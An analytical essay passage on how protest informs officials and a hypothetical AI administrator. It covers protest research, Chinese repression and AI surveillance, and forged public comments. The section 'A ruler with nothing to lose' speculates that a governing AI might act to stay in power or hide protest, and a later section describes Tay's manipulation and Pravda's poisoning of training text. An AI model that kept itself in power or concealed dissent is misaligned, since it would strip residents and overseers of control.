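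Leuschner asked the politicians how likely they were to listen to the protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party. Peaceful protest raised the average of these three ratings by 0.25 points. Crowd size had no clear effect on the average, though a larger crowd made politicians more likely to raise the issue within their party, less likely to ignore the protest and more likely to want the police there. The specific demand worked no better than the vague one.

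Leuschner then asked the politicians what share of the protesters would be their own voters. On average, they said 33% for a peaceful protest and 25% for a disruptive one. Left-wing politicians expected a similar share at both, and were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful marchers. Politicians further to the right expected more of their voters at the peaceful protest, and were more willing to listen to the marchers.

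This pattern suggests that politicians listen more when they think the crowd includes their supporters. But the question about voters came after the questions about how politicians would respond, so some may have decided to listen and then assumed that the protesters were on their side. Left-wing politicians may also have listened to squatters because they agreed with them about housing. The protests were also hypothetical, and politicians may not do what they say they would.

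Leuschner's finding on size seems to conflict with Wouters and Walgrave's, but the experiments used different crowd sizes. A crowd of 500 was the small march in one and the large protest in the other. Leuschner also didn't tell politicians how many people to expect. An AI administrator trained on officials' reactions to crowd size could therefore learn quite different rules from the two studies.

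### Protesters with more to lose

Gause compared roll-call votes in the US House of Representatives with protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the New York Times reported between 1991 and 1995. Research assistants recorded whether members voted in support of an issue that protesters in their own districts had raised. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters, and more likely still if the protesters came from groups with fewer resources.

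Schmidt, in *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, reports that legislators in this research were 46% more likely to support demands from Black protesters than from white ones, 40% more likely for Latino than for white protesters, and 32% more likely for low-income than for higher-income protesters. Gause gave these figures as 44%, 39% and 32% in Good Authority's *Black people have protested police killings for years* (2020).

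All of these figures compare one group of protesters with another, so the 46% figure for Black protesters doesn't measure how much their protests raised the chance of a favourable vote compared with no protest. It is unclear from either account whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points. If legislators supported white protesters' demands 40% of the time, they would support Black protesters' demands 58% of the time under a relative increase of 46%, and 86% of the time under an increase of 46 percentage points.

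These gaps remain when protests are equal in size, disruptiveness and media attention. Gause interprets them as legislators responding to the burden of protesting. Black and low-income Americans tend to have less time and money and face harsher policing, so those who march anyway show that they care a great deal. If this is right, legislators make roughly the correction an administrator would need to make for a worker who gives up a shift to march.

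However, Gause used race and income as stand-ins for burden, and they may also reflect other things. Nobody assigned protests to districts at random, so districts where Black residents protest may differ in other ways that affect how their representatives vote. The New York Times also didn't report every protest. Gause made a more direct comparison of effort by comparing marches and rallies with online petitions and social media posts. Legislators were only 10% more likely to support the in-person protests.

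Gause argues that the legislators respond this way for electoral reasons, because people who overcome high barriers to protest will probably also turn out to vote against a representative who ignores them. If so, legislators in safe seats should respond less. Gause's book *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) reports that a legislator's party, race or electoral vulnerability changes the degree of support for low-resource protesters but seldom its direction. So fear of losing the next election is probably not the whole explanation. But a seat may be safe because its holder has long responded to protest, so support from safe legislators doesn't prove that they are learning about policy.

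### Clear messages and full agendas

Officials have to notice a protest and understand what it is about before it can change a policy. Fassiotto and Soule (2017), in *Loud and Clear*, studied women's protests in the United States from 1961 to 1995 and the attention Congress gave to the issues they raised. Protests with focused messages were more likely to have an effect than those with unfocused ones, and the strength of the signal also mattered.

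This agrees with the effect of unity on Belgian politicians, and the signalling models may explain why. If 1,000 people march and half of them carry banners about an unrelated cause, an administrator can't tell how many oppose its bus plan. Leuschner's finding that a specific housing proposal made no difference is consistent with this, because a message can be focused without making a detailed demand. Fassiotto and Soule's evidence is limited mainly because it comes from one movement and measures attention, and a legislature can attend to an issue and still decide against the protesters.

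Evidence is mixed on whether protest changes legislative agendas at all. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2012) tracked the number and size of demonstrations on 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. They found that earlier protest significantly affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation.

Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, reached a more sceptical conclusion after adding opinion polls to the comparison. They studied Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States over periods between 1974 and 2011. For each year, they compared the share of new laws on each topic with the amount of protest about it and the share of people who called it the country's most important problem. Changes in public priorities predicted changes in legislation. Protest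 had no direct effect overall, and in the issue-by-issue analysis it had one only on social welfare. On education, housing and unemployment, protest strengthened the effect of public priorities on legislation.

This suggests that an AI administrator that ran regular surveys might learn little more from a march. But annual shares of legislation don't show whether a housing law gave protesters what they wanted, and they could easily miss a protest by ten patients that saved a hospital bus stop. National polls about the most important problem would miss those patients' concern too.

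### What rain can show

The same shift in public opinion may cause both a large protest and a change in policy, in which case the policy might have changed even if nobody had marched. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to separate the effect of the crowd from that of public opinion. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Rain keeps people at home whatever they think about taxes, so it changed the size of the crowds independently of local opinion.

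Places with good weather that day later had a stronger local movement, more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also responded by voting more conservatively.

A ruler who interpreted crowds as the signalling models describe would allow for the weather. If rain keeps 40% of people at home, 600 marchers in the rain are as strong a sign of discontent as 1,000 in sunshine. If the rallies had only revealed existing opinion and legislators had made this correction, good weather would have made no difference on average to how they voted. It did make a difference, so either legislators took the larger crowds in good weather as a sign of stronger discontent, or the rallies changed something that legislators responded to.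 Madestam and colleagues argue that rallies influenced people's political views as well as revealing them.

The study therefore shows that crowds can change votes in Congress, but it doesn't show that legislators learned about the merits of a policy. They may have changed their votes to keep their seats after seeing a stronger movement and a more conservative electorate. The study also assumes that rain on that day affected later politics only through the rallies, and it covers one movement at one unusual moment. An AI administrator could correct for rain more precisely than any politician. But if a sunny rally had changed what residents wanted, the AI would need further evidence to detect the change, because it would have discounted the extra marchers as an effect of the weather.

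### Taking the election away

An administrator that faced no election would have no supporters to favour, so it would not have the bias that Leuschner's results suggest. It would also lack the reason Gause gives for officials to take a determined group of poor residents seriously. How much their protest counted would depend only on the administrator's objective and its model of people.

Elections can also help officials learn. The council in the earlier example lost 9 units if it dropped a sound plan and 1 if it kept a harmful one. It therefore wanted to be 90% sure of harm before dropping a plan, and couldn't learn from residents who were right 60% of the time. Suppose voters will punish the council for keeping a plan that turns out to be harmful, adding 4 units to its loss in that case. The council will then drop a plan once it is about 64% sure of harm, and the formula no longer rules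 out an informative protest.

Designers could give an administrator the same incentive by making its objective give more weight to the harm from bad plans. The incentive has to depend on how the plan turns out, because if voters punished the council for ignoring any large march, the council would sometimes drop plans it still believed were good, as the mayor did.

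## Protest as information in governments without free elections

The Chinese Communist Party does not need protesters' votes, yet its officials let many protests go ahead. China had 87,000 protests in 2005, the last year for which the authorities released a figure, according to World Politics Review's *Protest as Participation*. Like an AI administrator, the party cannot be voted out, has trouble finding out what people are angry about, and can choose whether to permit protest.

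### Why a one-party state lets workers protest

Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, used a formal model and evidence from China to explain why an authoritarian ruler would tolerate some protests. Without competitive elections, a free press or an active civil society, the ruler struggles to identify which groups have become dangerously discontented and which local officials are failing. Small protests about narrow economic complaints provide some of this information, so the ruler informally tolerates and may even encourage them. For example, a mayor may report that every factory pays its workers on time, but 30 unpaid workers protesting at a factory gate show the central government that the report is false.

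Lorentzen's analysis also predicts that protest is most frequent where discontent is neither very high nor very low. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a ruler governs 20 groups of workers and doesn't know which are angry. Giving an angry group nothing carries an expected loss of 5 units, because the group may eventually revolt. Paying off any group costs 2 units. If the ruler permits protest, the angry groups identify themselves and the ruler pays only them. But their protests may merge into an uprising, and this risk grows with the number of angry groups.

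| | Low discontent | Middling discontent | High discontent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry groups | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Expected loss from an uprising if protest is legal | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Total loss: permit protest, pay the angry groups | 2 | 22 | 80 |
| Total loss: ban protest, pay nobody | 5 | 30 | 75 |
| Total loss: ban protest, pay everybody | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The ruler permits protest when discontent is low or middling, but bans it and pays everybody when discontent is high. An outsider would therefore see one protest at low discontent, six at middling and none at high, and might mistake the highest discontent for the lowest. Lorentzen similarly warns against assuming that more protest means more discontent or a weaker regime.

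Chinese protests tend to be small and about money. In *Social unrest in China*, Göbel analysed social media posts about 74,452 protests between June 2013 and June 2016. Labour disputes, mostly over unpaid wages, accounted for 42% of the protests. Among the roughly 8,000 protests with a crowd estimate, the overwhelming majority had fewer than 50 participants.

These records are much better evidence of tolerance than of learning, because the posts rarely mention whether protesters got what they wanted. Göbel also suggests that the authorities can tell from a low turnout that they can safely ignore a grievance. Officials may therefore tolerate small protests because they are harmless, whether or not anyone in the capital learns from them.

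### Protests about values and protests about land

The protests that Lorentzen expects a ruler to tolerate don't challenge the ruler's right to govern. Steinhardt and Yang, in *Value-driven Contention in China*, explain why scholars expect the state to treat demands for elections or human rights differently. Workers who demand back pay seek a benefit only for their own group, and they usually accuse their employer of breaking official rules. People who demand free elections speak for the public as a whole, so their protest could spread to other classes and regions. Göbel also points out that money can't settle a demand for civil rights.

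Steinhardt and Yang examined how the state responded to 3,104 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. They identified 67 that promoted political values at odds with the regime. Police attended and repressed these protests less often than others. In February 2016, for example, a group in a Shanghai park held up a banner demanding the release of all prisoners of conscience, and there were no reports of police or violence. But the protesters in these 67 cases almost never won a concession.

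Steinhardt and Yang conclude that the state tolerates some open criticism when the criticism is unlikely to spread. The danger of a protest therefore seems to depend on its reach as well as its subject. But their data cover only protests that took place, so they can't show how many others the police stopped beforehand.

Land disputes fit Lorentzen's account less well. Göbel (2020), in *The Political Logic of Protest Repression in China*, found that authorities very rarely repressed small, peaceful labour protests in cities. Rural riots over land grabs, evictions or pollution nearly always ended in arrests or state-sanctioned violence, even when few people took part. Riots are more threatening than pickets, which explains some of the difference. But repression was also closely related to how much concessions would cost local governments.

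A central government that wants protest to expose bad local officials should want to hear about those who seize land, but those same officials often decide how the police respond to protests. Cai and Chen argue that under Xi Jinping, China's central government has signalled that it will tolerate local coercion, which discourages people from mobilising. An AI administrator would have a similar problem if it let a bus contractor handle complaints about the contractor's own buses.

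### Leipzig's Monday demonstrations

In East Germany, protest informed the public as well as the government, and the government didn't survive it. Peace prayers at Leipzig's Nikolaikirche grew into a street demonstration on Monday 25 September 1989. Two weeks later, on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched despite the danger that the army would intervene, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*. The march ended peacefully, and people in many other towns soon followed its example.

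Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied five cycles of Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, 42 demonstrations in all. East Berlin had the largest single demonstration, on 4 November 1989, but Leipzig had the highest turnout that autumn, both in total and as a share of the local population.

Lohmann interprets the demonstrations as an informational cascade, in which people learn from the size of one crowd and then decide whether to join the next. The crowds made public some hidden information about the nature of the regime, which undermined its ability to survive.

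Citizens can learn a great deal about public opinion from a protest even when their ruler learns almost nothing. Suppose that a march of 70,000 is 20 times as likely if most people want the government gone as it is if they don't. A resident who had put the chance that most people want this at 10% would now put it at 69%, and many thousands of residents who want the government gone could learn in this way that their neighbours probably agree. A ruler with good informers, who had already put the chance at 95%, would move only to 99.7%.

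East German researchers had been conducting anonymous written polls, usually with more than 1,000 respondents. Lohmann judged that the poll results had a negligible effect on the cascade, because most of the public didn't know about them. Polls that only officials read can therefore inform a government without helping citizens act together.

It is hard to tell how much of Leipzig's turnout came from people learning about each other. Changes in the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had probably made protest less dangerous, and the peaceful march on 9 October suggested that the next one would be safer too. Lohmann acknowledges that a more complex model would let people learn how repressive the regime was from how the police acted. Lohmann also cites researchers who emphasise that Leipzig was a natural meeting point, which made it easier to coordinate.

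The Monday demonstrations later faded, and Lohmann argues that this was because they had less left to reveal. If so, a shrinking crowd need not mean that people have become more content.

### Seeing the protest and hiding it from others

A ruler who wants information but fears an uprising would ideally see every protest and hide them all from the public. China's treatment of Lu Yuyu, who compiled the posts in Göbel's database, is consistent with this. Lu searched social media for reports of protests, checked them and published them on a website. The authorities arrested him in June 2016, and he later received a four-year prison sentence for "picking quarrels". By contrast, only 16% of the entries in the database mention security forces or hired men beating the protesters themselves.

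More recent censorship follows the same pattern. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* examined 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from the second half of that year. Two-thirds had disappeared. Posts that showed the authorities detaining protesters or using violence against them had some of the highest deletion rates. Göbel's work suggests this may be because a crackdown can alarm onlookers who had no interest in the original complaint.

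Censors can read a post before they delete it, so the state may keep information that the public loses. But local officials may hide embarrassing protests from their superiors.

Censorship can mislead anyone who relies on public data. Freedom House counted 5,343 protests in China in 2025, 44% more than in 2024, but only 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes much of this fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, and estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin halved. An AI administrator that learned about discontent from public posts might have taken the fall as a sign that people's lives had improved.

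### Preventing a protest and punishing one

In March 2011, the Zimbabwean authorities heard that the opposition was planning a march. They mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and nobody marched. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds and beat protesters. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) uses these cases to distinguish prevention, which stops a protest before it starts, from suppression, which punishes people once they have turned out. Under suppression, but not prevention, the government can count the crowd before it acts.

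In Andirin and colleagues' model, a regime blocks any protest it thinks is likely enough to happen. If its cutoff is 40%, it blocks a march that looks 60% likely, so the protests that do occur come as a surprise. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much protest a government prevents by checking whether predictable protests take place.

Andirin and colleagues built a monthly index of prevention on this principle, using a risk-management firm's security alerts from 2010 to 2019. A country scores as less preventive in months when an alert warned of a protest in advance. The measure is crude, because a month in which nobody had a reason to protest also looks preventive. But the index tracked known periods of martial law and emergency well, and often indicated prevention even in months when some protests occurred.

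They found that suppression predicted international sanctions but prevention didn't. For example, the United States only expressed concern about Zimbabwe's actions in 2011 but imposed new sanctions over violence there in 2018. Punishing only visible violence can therefore encourage governments to stop protests earlier. Governments also increased prevention, but not suppression, when higher export prices gave them more resources.

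An AI administrator that controlled permits, transport and public spaces could prevent many protests without violence. A legislature that checked only for arrests and injuries would miss this. It could instead apply Andirin and colleagues' test by checking how many of residents' openly planned protests took place.

Governments can also try to prevent protests publicly, by refusing permission. In Russia, about a third of protests in 2017 went ahead without it. In *This Rally Is Not Authorized*, Tertytchnaya compared anti-corruption protests that supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny held in many towns on 12 June that year. People approved of the demonstrators less in places where the protest was unauthorised. In a survey experiment, telling people that a protest lacked permission also reduced support for it, but only among those who regarded the law and the authorities as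 legitimate. If residents trusted an AI administrator, its refusal of a permit might similarly make them discount a march they would otherwise take seriously.

According to Washington Monthly's *Repression and Mass Protests in Non Democratic Regimes* (2011), Kricheli, Livne and Magaloni argue that protests are rarer under more violent regimes but more likely to bring those regimes down, because they are a stronger sign of discontent.

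This might suggest that a ruler learns more by making protest dangerous, but the bus example shows the opposite. There, a large protest followed 60% of harmful plans and 10% of sound ones. Suppose that harsh penalties cut these figures to 6% and 0.1%:

| | Mild penalties | Harsh penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large protest | 25% | 2% |
| Chance of harm after a protest | 72% | 96% |
| Chance of harm after no protest | 16% | 29% |
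| Information value, in units | 1.1 | 0.17 |

When penalties are harsh, a protest is much stronger evidence of harm, but protests almost never happen, and the machine learns very little from their absence. Its estimate of harm starts at 30%, and about 98% of the time it ends at 29%.

### Facial recognition after unrest

Whether a ruler tolerates protest also depends on the ruler's ability to stop it. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) uses game theory to argue that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while those with a more moderate ability to repress it may allow open contestation. AI could give some rulers in the second group the ability to repress it fully.

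Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for evidence of this in China. They matched reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Only about one in four episodes was a protest, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases of this AI by police and other security agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

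Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Places with more unrest were buying more AI, so comparing places with more and less AI would not have shown its effect. Instead, they used weather to predict when unrest was likely. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures that had accumulated one standard deviation more security AI, and smaller by half or more if they had also added cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies had bought.

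The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise. The technology also did not spread at random, although past unrest did not explain the result. The study measures what agencies bought, not how they used it. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials use facial recognition to identify new faces in a protest, track suspicious people and deter others from joining.

Officials bought more AI even when the weather had helped cause the unrest. A ruler trying to measure discontent would make some allowance for the weather, as with the rain at the Tea Party rallies. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be unable to tell what caused the unrest, or may fear that any unrest will lead to more. Bad weather can also cause real hardship, so some of this unrest may have reflected genuine grievances. Still, officials buy facial recognition in response to the threat a crowd poses, and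 they can do so without finding out what the crowd wants.

The purchases may also make control easier in future. Firms that won security contracts after unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Can surveillance replace what protest reveals?

Surveillance could replace some of the information that protest provides. An administrator with access to payroll records could find unpaid workers before they protested. Unpaid wages and other labour disputes cause more than 40% of the protests in Göbel's data. Bus sensors could also detect a missed connection without anyone complaining. In both cases, the administrator already knows what should happen and only needs to learn whether it has.

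An administrator can observe what people do much more easily than how much something matters to them. A camera can identify everyone at a march, but it can't measure how much is at stake for the people who stayed at home. Ticket records may show that a patient has stopped taking the bus to the hospital, but the patient may have recovered, found a lift or given up on treatment. The administrator could ask, but people who know that it can identify and punish them have a reason to give a safe answer.

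Surveillance meant to replace the information from protests can also destroy that information. If facial recognition makes people afraid to march, it works much like the harsh penalties in the table, and a quiet city is no longer a sign that a plan is sound. Beraja and colleagues found less unrest where security agencies had more AI, but they did not measure whether those agencies understood residents any better.

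People also adapt their protests to what a government will tolerate. Citizens in China can use past repression and official responses to judge whether a public protest is worth the risk, according to LSE (2023). If wage protests are safe and political ones are not, people with both kinds of complaint will tend to march about wages. An administrator that learned from these marches would overestimate how much people care about money compared with everything else.

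### A ruler with nothing to lose

Lorentzen's case for tolerating small protests would also apply to an AI administrator that relied on contractors, agencies or other AI systems for information. Any of these might report that buses were running well when they weren't, and a small protest would give the administrator an independent check on those reports.

East Germany's rulers had good reason to fear protest, because it let residents find out about each other, and the rulers lost power as a result. An administrator that wanted only to serve residents, but was unsure how, would not have that reason. It might even gain from open discussion, since citizens who shared information in Battaglini and colleagues' experiment sent more informative messages.

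A machine could still have reasons to stay in power. It might have a fixed objective that a successor would abandon, or it might predict that it would serve residents better than they could serve themselves. It might also work for people who want to keep power. China's security agencies already use AI for this purpose, and an AI administrator that answered to a ruling party could have the party's reasons for hiding protest, as well as control of its cameras.

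Even without that interest, an AI administrator could learn the wrong lessons from how autocrats treat protest. An autocrat needs to know which groups are dangerous, and ten hospital patients who lose their bus stop are not. Autocrats also have the most to fear from protests about how the country should be run, but a machine unsure of its objective could learn more from these protests than from another dispute over unpaid wages, because they concern what it should be trying to achieve. If its designers trained it on the records of Chinese officials, it would learn to pay off the workers and give nothing to the people with the banner.

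## Documented cases of manufactured and strategic protest

Lobbyists can fake a protest, just as censors can hide a real one. Most documented forgeries are written comments to public bodies, because one person with a computer can submit a million comments but can't stage a large demonstration alone.

### Eighteen million false comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report.

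Both sides submitted fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing repeal, and over 1.6 million more on that side came from a source that investigators couldn't identify. The two sides' totals were nearly equal, and together the fake comments outnumbered the genuine ones by about four to one.

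The industry's campaign hired marketing firms, which copied names and addresses they already held and falsely claimed those people had agreed to take part. One firm used details from a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. However, the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

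According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The comments could therefore succeed without changing anyone's mind, by giving him an excuse for a decision he already favoured. An AI administrator wouldn't need such cover, but a council that had to approve its plans might.

These forgeries were crude and repetitive, whereas a language model can write a different letter every time. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner point out in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of all submissions.

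### Letters to 7,200 legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested whether officials would notice that letters were written by AI. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and used these to get GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. They sent about 7,200 US state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and compared how often the legislators replied to each kind.

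The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was only about 2 percentage points lower overall. On gun control and health the rates were almost identical, and on education GPT-3 got slightly more replies, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes its rate was about 4 points lower.

A reply shows that a legislator's office thought a letter worth answering, but not that the legislator changed a belief or a vote. Some recipients spotted mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. But GPT-3 is now very old, and current models would make far fewer such mistakes.

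Kreps and Kriner's larger worry is that machine-written letters give officials reason to trust honest letters less too. The effort of writing a letter used to be evidence that the sender cared about the issue, but a machine can write one with no effort.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though its agenda items usually draw a handful of comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech, reports that CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, generated the emails for a public affairs consultant.

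Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, and nobody has established how many of the emails were false. Even if the five replies were a random sample, they would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being false.

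It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Many board members cited concerned citizens in explaining their votes, and one said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town", according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). The consultant said the emails made "a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article. The board also faced real opposition from a gas utility, business groups and, by the consultant's count, almost 40 local governments, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge. A single switched vote would have produced a tie, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have been decisive.

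Ohio's Power Siting Board had a similar problem in March 2026, when it refused a permit for a large solar farm. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that dozens of the comments against the project appeared to use false names or addresses. The board acknowledged this but still found substantial opposition, relying heavily on objections from local governments. That reasoning is not absurd, because finding forged objections doesn't prove that there are few real ones.

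People can exaggerate the scale of a protest without writing fake comments. Until September 2026, the US government's website for comments on regulations added however many people a sender claimed to represent to its count, so senders could make it display almost any total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) says that reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

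Some official channels still seem to receive few AI-generated comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detection tool classed only two of 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings as fully AI-generated. But those proceedings were technical, and most of the comments came from companies and trade groups. Forgers have more reason to target decisions where the number of commenters might affect the outcome.

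### Teaching a machine the wrong lesson

All the bodies above had human readers. The best-known case of a machine that learned from a hostile group is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

Tay is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases, it learned nothing from them. Still, the case fits the formal result that one determined demonstrator can shift a machine's estimate of the average. A system that accepts input from anyone will receive the most from people who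 are trying to steer it.

Newer attempts target the text used to train language models. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The network seems to be aimed mainly at programs that collect training text. An AI administrator built on a model trained on this text could start with a false picture of what residents want before reading any of their comments.

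Schroeder and colleagues also warn of swarms, large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, vary what they write and adapt to replies. Much of this is a forecast. Their main example from before generative AI, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. A governing AI that monitored public opinion might be more exposed, because it might read all the posts that most people never saw.

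### How forgery changes the bus example

In the bus example, a large protest follows 60% of harmful plans and 10% of sound ones. Suppose that a forged crowd, which the machine can't tell from a real one, now appears 30% of the time whatever the truth. A harmful plan then avoids an apparent protest only if the public stays at home and no forger acts, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. So 72% of harmful plans draw an apparent protest and, by the same reasoning, so do 37% of sound ones:

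P(harm given protest) = (0.30 × 0.72) / (0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.37) = 0.216 / 0.475 = 0.45

A large protest now raises the machine's estimate of harm to 45%, compared with 72% before. With 10 units at stake either way, going ahead is still worth about 0.9 units, so the machine builds the routes. The possibility of forgery therefore harms real protesters even when nobody forges anything, because a careful machine discounts the hospital patients' genuine march when it can't be sure the march is real. In this example, protest stops affecting the decision once forged crowds appear more than about 22% of the time.

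The machine is right to be sceptical. If it treated every apparent protest as genuine and dropped the plan, it would average about 3.6 units per plan, compared with 4 if it ignored protest altogether. Both are worse for residents than the 5.1 it would have averaged without forgery.

This gives a plan's supporters a reason to forge opposition to it. A contractor who would profit from the new routes could send clumsy fake objections, wait for someone to expose them and let the real objectors take the blame. Schroeder and colleagues expect that some manipulators will welcome exposure because it spreads confusion, and that people will falsely accuse real users of being bots. An administrator that found forged objections should remove them, but should not treat them as evidence that the remaining objectors were lying.

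### Reading arguments and detecting machines

One defence against manufactured protest is to stop counting comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that a few substantive ones may contain most of the useful information. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Officials would treat form letters as a sign of public concern, but not as independent technical evidence.

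This works well when the machine is wrong about means, but badly when it is wrong about ends. If a comment points out that the connecting bus leaves two minutes too early, the administrator can check the timetable, whether a resident, a lobbyist or a language model wrote the comment. But the claim that 5,000 people would accept a slower journey to keep the hospital stop is useful only if those people exist.

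Some US agencies are considering software that detects AI-written text, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy close to 90% for older detectors. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments were forged and a detector were right 90% of the time about both forged and genuine comments, it would flag 900 of each. If an agency then discarded the flagged comments, half of those it discarded would be genuine.

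Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor guide to whether a person holds the view expressed, which is what matters for the bus plan. A resident with poor English may ask a chatbot to write down a sincere complaint, while a forger can pay people to type fake ones. One FCC filing in the Technology Policy Institute's check, from a satellite company, appeared to combine lawyers' arguments with routine passages drafted by AI.

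### Checking identity, charging and turning up

Matching names against a register would have done little to stop the net neutrality forgers, who often used real people's names. The administrator would have to contact the people named, or make everyone log in securely. The California agency is considering a secure portal.

But the residents with the most to fear from giving their names may also have the strongest complaints. A tenant in public housing might not want to object by name to the AI that allocates flats. A separate body could confirm that each objector was a real resident and pass on only the total. Residents would then have to trust that body, which may be hard if the administrator runs everything else.

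Charging for comments would make forgery more expensive. The broadband campaign paid about 49 cents for each fake comment. At that price, faking the 20,000 objections needed to cancel a route change under the hypothetical statute would cost about $10,000, very little for a company with a contract at stake. A fee of $5 per comment would have cost the broadband industry more than $42 million extra. But honest commenters would also have had to pay the fee, and a rich enough industry might have paid it anyway.

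Physical protest is much harder to fake in large numbers because software can't attend in person. About 250 people joined the Californian board's meeting, some of them online. That is far fewer than 20,000, but each person's participation is much better evidence. However, physical protest excludes people for whom turning up is too great a burden, like the hospital patients.

How much these exclusions matter depends on who stays away. The last two rows of this table use made-up figures for a check that stops all forgery but also deters genuine protesters:

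| | Harmful plans that draw a protest | Sound plans that draw a protest | Chance of harm after a protest | Information value, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 60% | 10% | 72% | 1.1 |
| Forged crowds 30% of the time | 72% | 37% | 45% | 0 |
| Check halves all genuine protest | 30% | 5% | 72% | 0.55 |
| Check mainly deters the people harmed | 15% | 9% | 42% | 0 |

If the check deters everyone equally, it restores half of the information lost to forgery. If it mainly deters hospital patients, the machine learns no more than it did from the forged crowds, and may be more confident in its mistake because it has verified every marcher.

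Kreps and Kriner suggest that politicians rely more on polls and town meetings. However, AI can also fake responses to online polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of data quality checks in 6,000 trials. An administrator could instead choose residents at random and send someone to ask them. This is slow, but a forger can't volunteer for the sample. Like a national poll, though, a random sample could easily miss a group as small as the ten patients.

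### Real people who exaggerate

Forged protest expresses preferences that nobody has, while exaggerated protest overstates a real person's stake. In an earlier Ohio solar case, one actual resident filed 28 comments, according to Energy Central's *Rural Ohioans Support Solar*. Ohio Capital Journal (2025) reported that the developer reviewed more than 2,500 comments and found, after accounting for repeats, that 80% of commenters supported the project. The developer had an interest in that result, but counting each person once is a sensible rule whoever applies it.

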